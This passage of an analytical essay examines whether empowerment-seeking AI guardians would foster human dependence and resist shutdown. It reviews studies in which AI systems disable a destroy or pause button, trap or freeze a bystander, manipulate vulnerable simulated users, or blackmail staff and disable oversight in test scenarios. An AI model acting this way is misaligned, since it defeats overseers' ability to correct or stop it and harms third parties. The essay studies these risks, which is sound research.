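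(1 − *f*)/7 + *f*/6 < (1 − *f*)/8 + *f*/2

which is true if *f* is above about 5 per cent. Settings that penalise low power more heavily could reduce this to about 2 per cent. A guardian that assumed it would be out of action one day in a thousand would therefore still prefer her to be dependent. Designers could make it assume more failures than they really expected, but it would then also spend more effort on preparing for them.

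Another remedy would be to calculate each person's power both with and without the AI's help, and forbid the AI to let the unaided power fall. Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar rule for humanity's total power, but their total includes power that people have only with the AI's help. A rule about unaided power would directly protect self-sufficiency, but it would protect override capacity only if the goals used to calculate power included judging and replacing the AI.

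### When an empowering AI refuses to be paused

Heitzig and Potham also analyse a case in which a person might have two buttons, one that pauses the AI and one that destroys it. The AI decides whether the buttons work. It values them because the choice between pausing and not pausing doubles the number of combinations of goals the person can reach, which adds one bit to her power. The example gives her no way to discover that the AI has made a mistake.

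For most settings, the AI disables the destroy button, because destroying the AI would permanently remove the power it lends the human. It usually leaves the pause button on, unless it expects her to pause too often or she relies too heavily on the AI. In the paper's numerical example, she has 100 bits of power with the AI and 90 without it, and the AI allows pausing only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about one in eleven.

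The proof seems to contain an error: it raises the number of bits to a negative power, while the paper's main formulas raise 2 to the negative of that number. Correcting this and using the simplest settings lowers the limit in the example to about one in a thousand. The general conclusion still holds, and the effect of dependence becomes stronger. By the same calculation, the woman who could reach eight goals with help and two alone would keep her pause button only if the AI expected her to use it less than about a third of the time. If she had learned to manage alone, she could use it as often as she liked and still keep it.

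If people depended heavily enough on an empowering guardian, it would thus disconnect its off switch for their benefit, rather than leave them with a switch that would be too harmful to use. The guardian might also become harder to judge over time. Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI doing research could share findings that only it could understand, which would increase its own power more than anyone else's.

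The objective gives some protection to small groups, such as the overseers whom a welfare-maximising guardian might sacrifice. A parameter, *ξ*, sets how much weight it gives to the least powerful people. Suppose everyone starts with one bit of power. Then no gain to 2^*ξ* − 1 or fewer others can justify taking away one person's only bit. If *ξ* is 3, that person is protected against gains to seven others. Protecting a single overseer against gains to eight billion people would require a *ξ* of about 33.

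### The user and the bystander

Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested what happens when an AI empowers one person in the presence of another. They used Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated mazes that each contain an AI assistant and two simulated people, a user and a bystander. Each person earns a reward for reaching a star, and in some mazes must touch a key first. Both can stand on the star at once, so neither has to lose for the other to win.

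The assistant doesn't know where either of them wants to go. It learns to increase the user's empowerment, which here means how much the user's actions affect where the user ends up. Yang and colleagues also tried three simpler objectives, based on how many places the user could reach or how widely those places varied. They tested four mazes, in which the assistant had different abilities:

- pushing and pulling boxes next to it
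- only pushing them
- moving any box without having a body of its own
- moving any box and freezing the bystander for four steps.

The assistant disempowered the bystander in all four mazes, with all four objectives. In the first maze, it freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, which trapped the bystander. Stepping aside would have helped the user just as much, but the assistant's objective gave it no reason to prefer that. In the last maze, it learned to freeze the bystander increasingly often as training went on, although its objective didn't mention the bystander.

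Yang and colleagues then made 110 versions of the first maze by moving the key and the goals. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, so the assistant couldn't block it with the box. All 110 versions had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the result is weak evidence of how common the problem would be elsewhere. Yang and colleagues chose a maze with a bottleneck and a trapped user because they expected it to show the effect clearly.

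An assistant told to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 versions and had no significant effect in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward. But the user gained less empowerment and earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that ignored the bystander.

The bystander's position resembles that of the public under a guardian that serves a small group of principals. Such a guardian might keep the principals able to correct it while taking that ability away from everyone else, simply because that was easier. If it had to empower everyone, it might protect people more slowly or less completely. Yang and colleagues warn that joint empowerment would be hard to extend to many bystanders, because the assistant would have to know what each of them could do.

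Their measure doesn't distinguish power people have on their own from power that depends on the assistant. While the assistant is present, a user can get the same score whether it has moved a box out of a doorway or stands beside a locked door and opens it on request. If the assistant leaves, she keeps her way out only in the first case.

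## Do today's AI systems foster dependence, and would that show a motive?

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI systems for work, study and personal advice, although today's systems are not guardians. If this use makes people less capable, it is a small-scale example of how dependence can develop. That wouldn't show that the systems gain from the dependence, or that they encourage it to make themselves harder to switch off.

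### What would count as evidence

People may leave an AI system running because they see it accurately and trust it, or because it has captured them by weakening their information or options. Clark distinguishes these cases by tracing how the system influences its overseers. Suppose a regulator leaves a hospital's scheduling system running because its incident reports look good. Now suppose every report had to be accurate. If the system would then do worse, it had been gaining from reports that didn't match its conduct, which is capture. If it could still do just as well, it was influencing the regulator only through its real performance, which is trust.

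This test covers information but not options, so it would miss officials who read accurate reports but can't shut the system down without serious harm. Capture doesn't prove a motive either. Clark points out that overseers can't have informed trust in a system once they can no longer evaluate what it does. By his definition, if they then become any less willing to intervene, that counts as capture, even if the system never chose to deceive anyone.

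To find a motive, we have to ask whether the system would still foster dependence if doing so had no effect on its chance of being shut down. Suppose a tutoring program gives pupils full answers when it could give hints. Its owner then tells the program that it will be shut down on 1 March, however many pupils need it. If it keeps giving full answers, avoiding shutdown probably isn't the reason. If it switches to hints, avoiding shutdown becomes a serious possibility.

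Researchers could also vary who is asking. A system that wanted protection would have most reason to make developers, regulators and large customers dependent on it, and little to gain from the dependence of any one teenager asking for advice about a breakup.

Neither comparison would rule out a slower process of selection. If companies tend to keep the models that users can't bear to lose, models that happen to foster dependence will last longer than others. Dependence would then protect those models even though none of them had aimed for it.

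The main studies of dependence measure how often people rely on AI systems and what happens to their skills. They make neither comparison, so any conclusion about motive has to be indirect.

### Dependence in real conversations

The largest study of everyday use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at three institutions, including Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. They used AI models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

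Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

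The study also recorded how much people relied on Claude. At the severe level, users said they couldn't get through the day without it, and some asked it whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people who lacked or had rejected other support.

People usually asked for the verdicts and scripts that Claude gave them, and they seldom pushed back. In 0.018 per cent of conversations, the researchers found signs that someone had acted against their own values. Typically, the user had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted, and later regretted it. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret taking an AI's advice don't always come back to say so.

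Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether anyone became less capable over time. Their definition of disempowerment also leaves out much of the dependence that matters for a guardian. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in this sense. Similarly, a country that forgot how to run its power stations because an AI ran them might do well on this measure but be helpless in a blackout.

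The low rate in software development is weak evidence against a self-protective motive, since programmers probably have more say than most users in which AI systems their employers keep. But programmers may be losing skills that the study didn't measure.

### What models do when people lean on them

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 AI models on six behaviours they think support human agency, using 500 simulated messages for each behaviour. Another AI model scored each answer by deducting points from ten for each fault. Three of the behaviours are closely related to dependence.

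| What the simulated user does | What earns a high score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for help with a problem without being told the answer | Guiding the user with questions and background | 33.5% |
| Asks the model to make an important life decision | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | Declining, and explaining the model's limits and the risk of dependence | 33.0% |

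In the first test, the typical model explained the whole solution and then stated the answer, even though the user had asked it not to. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models to treat a correct answer as the goal. This is a simpler explanation than a wish to keep students ignorant, and it fits the behaviour just as well.

If a general tendency to seek dependence explained these scores, a model that did badly on one test would usually do badly on the others. Claude 4 Sonnet had the second-highest score for encouraging learning, at 57.5 per cent, but scored only 12.7 per cent for keeping social boundaries, where several models from the previous Claude generation had scored around 90 per cent. Such uneven changes look more like side effects of separate training decisions than the result of a single aim.

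The scores also depend on debatable judgements about what agency requires. When 468 people marked a sample of the answers, they often disagreed with one another, although the AI marker agreed moderately well with their average. Some users want a decision made for them and would find a model less helpful if it refused. Each test consisted of a single message, whereas people become dependent over many conversations. The newest models in the study date from 2025.

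### Skills after the help is gone

Controlled experiments give better evidence of what happens to people's abilities. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave some participants an AI assistant for twelve maths problems, then took it away for a final test. These participants solved more problems than a control group and gave up less often while they had the assistant, but they solved fewer and gave up more often once it was removed.

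Part of that gap may come from who was left in each group. The researchers excluded people who couldn't do basic fractions, but some people in the AI group may have used the assistant to pass that check. More people also seem to have dropped out of the control group, which could have left it with better solvers.

Other experiments have found similar effects. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues, in which high-school students with unrestricted AI help did better than a control group at maths practice but worse once they had to work alone. An AI tutor that gave more structured help largely avoided the harm. In a 2026 experiment by Shen and Tamkin, people who could use AI learned less about an unfamiliar programming library. But an earlier study by Karny and colleagues found no later loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted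 Verification* cautions that results like these don't establish lasting harm.

Most of these participants failed to gain a skill, which is different from losing one they already had. The closest evidence of a loss comes from medicine. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the risks of deskilling and addiction, describes a study in which doctors became substantially worse at colonoscopies after continued exposure to AI assistance. The study was observational, so other changes at the hospitals might explain some of the decline.

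People may also not notice how much they rely on help. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites experiments in which ChatGPT raised people's scores on logical reasoning, but they overestimated how well they had done. An overseer who made the same mistake might confidently approve a guardian's decisions, forgetting that the guardian had supplied most of the analysis.

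The harm seems to depend heavily on how people get help. In the logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked a simulated AI for help more often when asking cost them less. Those who asked did worse after the experimenters removed the AI, although people who find puzzles hard may also be more likely to ask. Later performance depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that showing learners feedback on their AI use made them rely on the AI for fewer answers and do better on a later test.

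The finding most relevant to a guardian is that designers can change the outcome. Two AI tutors may be equally capable but leave students with different skills, because one makes them think and the other gives them the answer. The experiments were too short to show what would happen to a society over generations, and they give no reason to think that the tutors that gave answers were trying to protect themselves.

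### Causes that need no motive

Training for approval is one obvious cause of dependence. Developers often collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions to train the first. If people like answers that make them dependent, this process may produce more such answers.

Sharma and colleagues found some support for this in more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was much lower when people had visibly acted against their own values, probably because many of them already regretted it. Ratings given at the time may therefore miss harm that people recognise only later.

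The researchers then examined a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people would prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and scored the answers with the preference model. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not much change how common disempowering answers were. In this case, training for approval would have done little to cause the problem or to fix it.

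A 2024 experiment by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues found a much stronger effect when language models were trained directly on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate the users who responded well to manipulation, even when these were only 2 per cent of users, and behaved normally with everyone else. Manipulation earned the models approval, and their chance of being switched off was not a factor.

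Among the conversations that users rated, disempowering ones also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Newer Claude models came out at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues say the cause is unclear. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or people with more serious problems may have started leaving ratings.

Companies also have commercial reasons to encourage use. A business that sells subscriptions gains when customers feel they can't cancel, whatever goals its model has. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", in which employers reward workers for using AI as much as possible, whether or not it improves their work. These workers may lose skills even if neither they nor the AI would have chosen that.

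Users may come to depend on AI for convenience alone. Most people who ask for a letter want the letter and would be annoyed by a writing lesson. Each request can be sensible even if, after ten years of them, the person struggles to write a condolence note.

Competition could have the same effect on whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call this "gradual disempowerment". As AI systems become better and cheaper than people at more kinds of work, they replace people in the economy, culture and other important systems. Those systems then depend less on human participation, so people have less power to make them serve human values. For example, a newspaper that kept its human editors might lose readers to one that didn't, until hardly any editors were left to decide what the public hears about.

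Sharma and colleagues add an earlier stage, in which people who work with AI outcompete people who work without it. If the work people do with AI reflects their values less faithfully, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appeared to be doing it.

In Clark's argument, a single system pursuing its own goal could bring about a similar result, with people keeping authority in name only. We can't tell from evidence of growing dependence which process is at work, but the remedies differ, since removing a guardian's incentive to avoid shutdown would not help the newspaper editors.

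### Can today's models work out the incentive?

Clark's experiment on eight AI models is more directly about motive. The conclusion he expected appeared in most of their answers. He published his plan and scoring rules before running the experiment, which makes it harder to adjust the test to fit the answers.

The first round failed, with an official score of zero out of eight. To pass, an answer had to recognise that possible intervention lowers what the agent can expect to achieve, rely on nothing about the content of the goal, and conclude that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely or less damaging. All eight answers met the first criterion, but none said explicitly that the content of the goal didn't matter, which Clark had required for the second.

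For the second round, Clark changed how he scored that requirement, reworded the premises, and asked each model for ten answers. Six of the eight models completed all three steps in more than half of their answers, which just met the minimum he had set for success. Seventeen answers were cut off, and Clark counted these against his prediction. If he had also accepted six cautiously worded answers, all eight models would have passed.

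Eleven answers used terms from the field, such as "corrigible", but none cited an author or a published result. Clark takes this as a sign that the models were reasoning rather than reciting. This is weak evidence, because the models may have learned the argument from books and websites without learning its source, and the reasoning of seven of the eight models was hidden.

Clark says the result establishes nothing about what any deployed system wants. A crime novelist can work out why a character would profit from murder without wanting to kill anyone.

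In other experiments, some AI models facing shutdown or replacement have disabled oversight or blackmailed simulated staff, though researchers had built the scenarios to bring out such behaviour. Those models were resisting an immediate threat, which is different from spending years making people need them.

### What developers say they want

AI companies publish documents describing how their models should behave, and may use them to produce training material. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to try to increase engagement or reliance for their own sake. It treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they have said they want to improve, Claude should help them do so. A late 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models to support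 people's ties to others and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant.

These documents are evidence of what the companies say they want, not of what the models do, though outsiders can hold the companies to them. Sharma and colleagues collected their conversations, and Sturgeon and colleagues published their first results, before Anthropic released its January 2026 constitution, so we can't tell from either study whether that constitution works.

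Even a model that followed such rules perfectly could leave a society dependent. If a million programmers each decided, on reflection, that they would rather have an AI write their code, the model would be right to help each of them. The country could then end up with no programmers able to check the AI's work, even though nobody had chosen that outcome.
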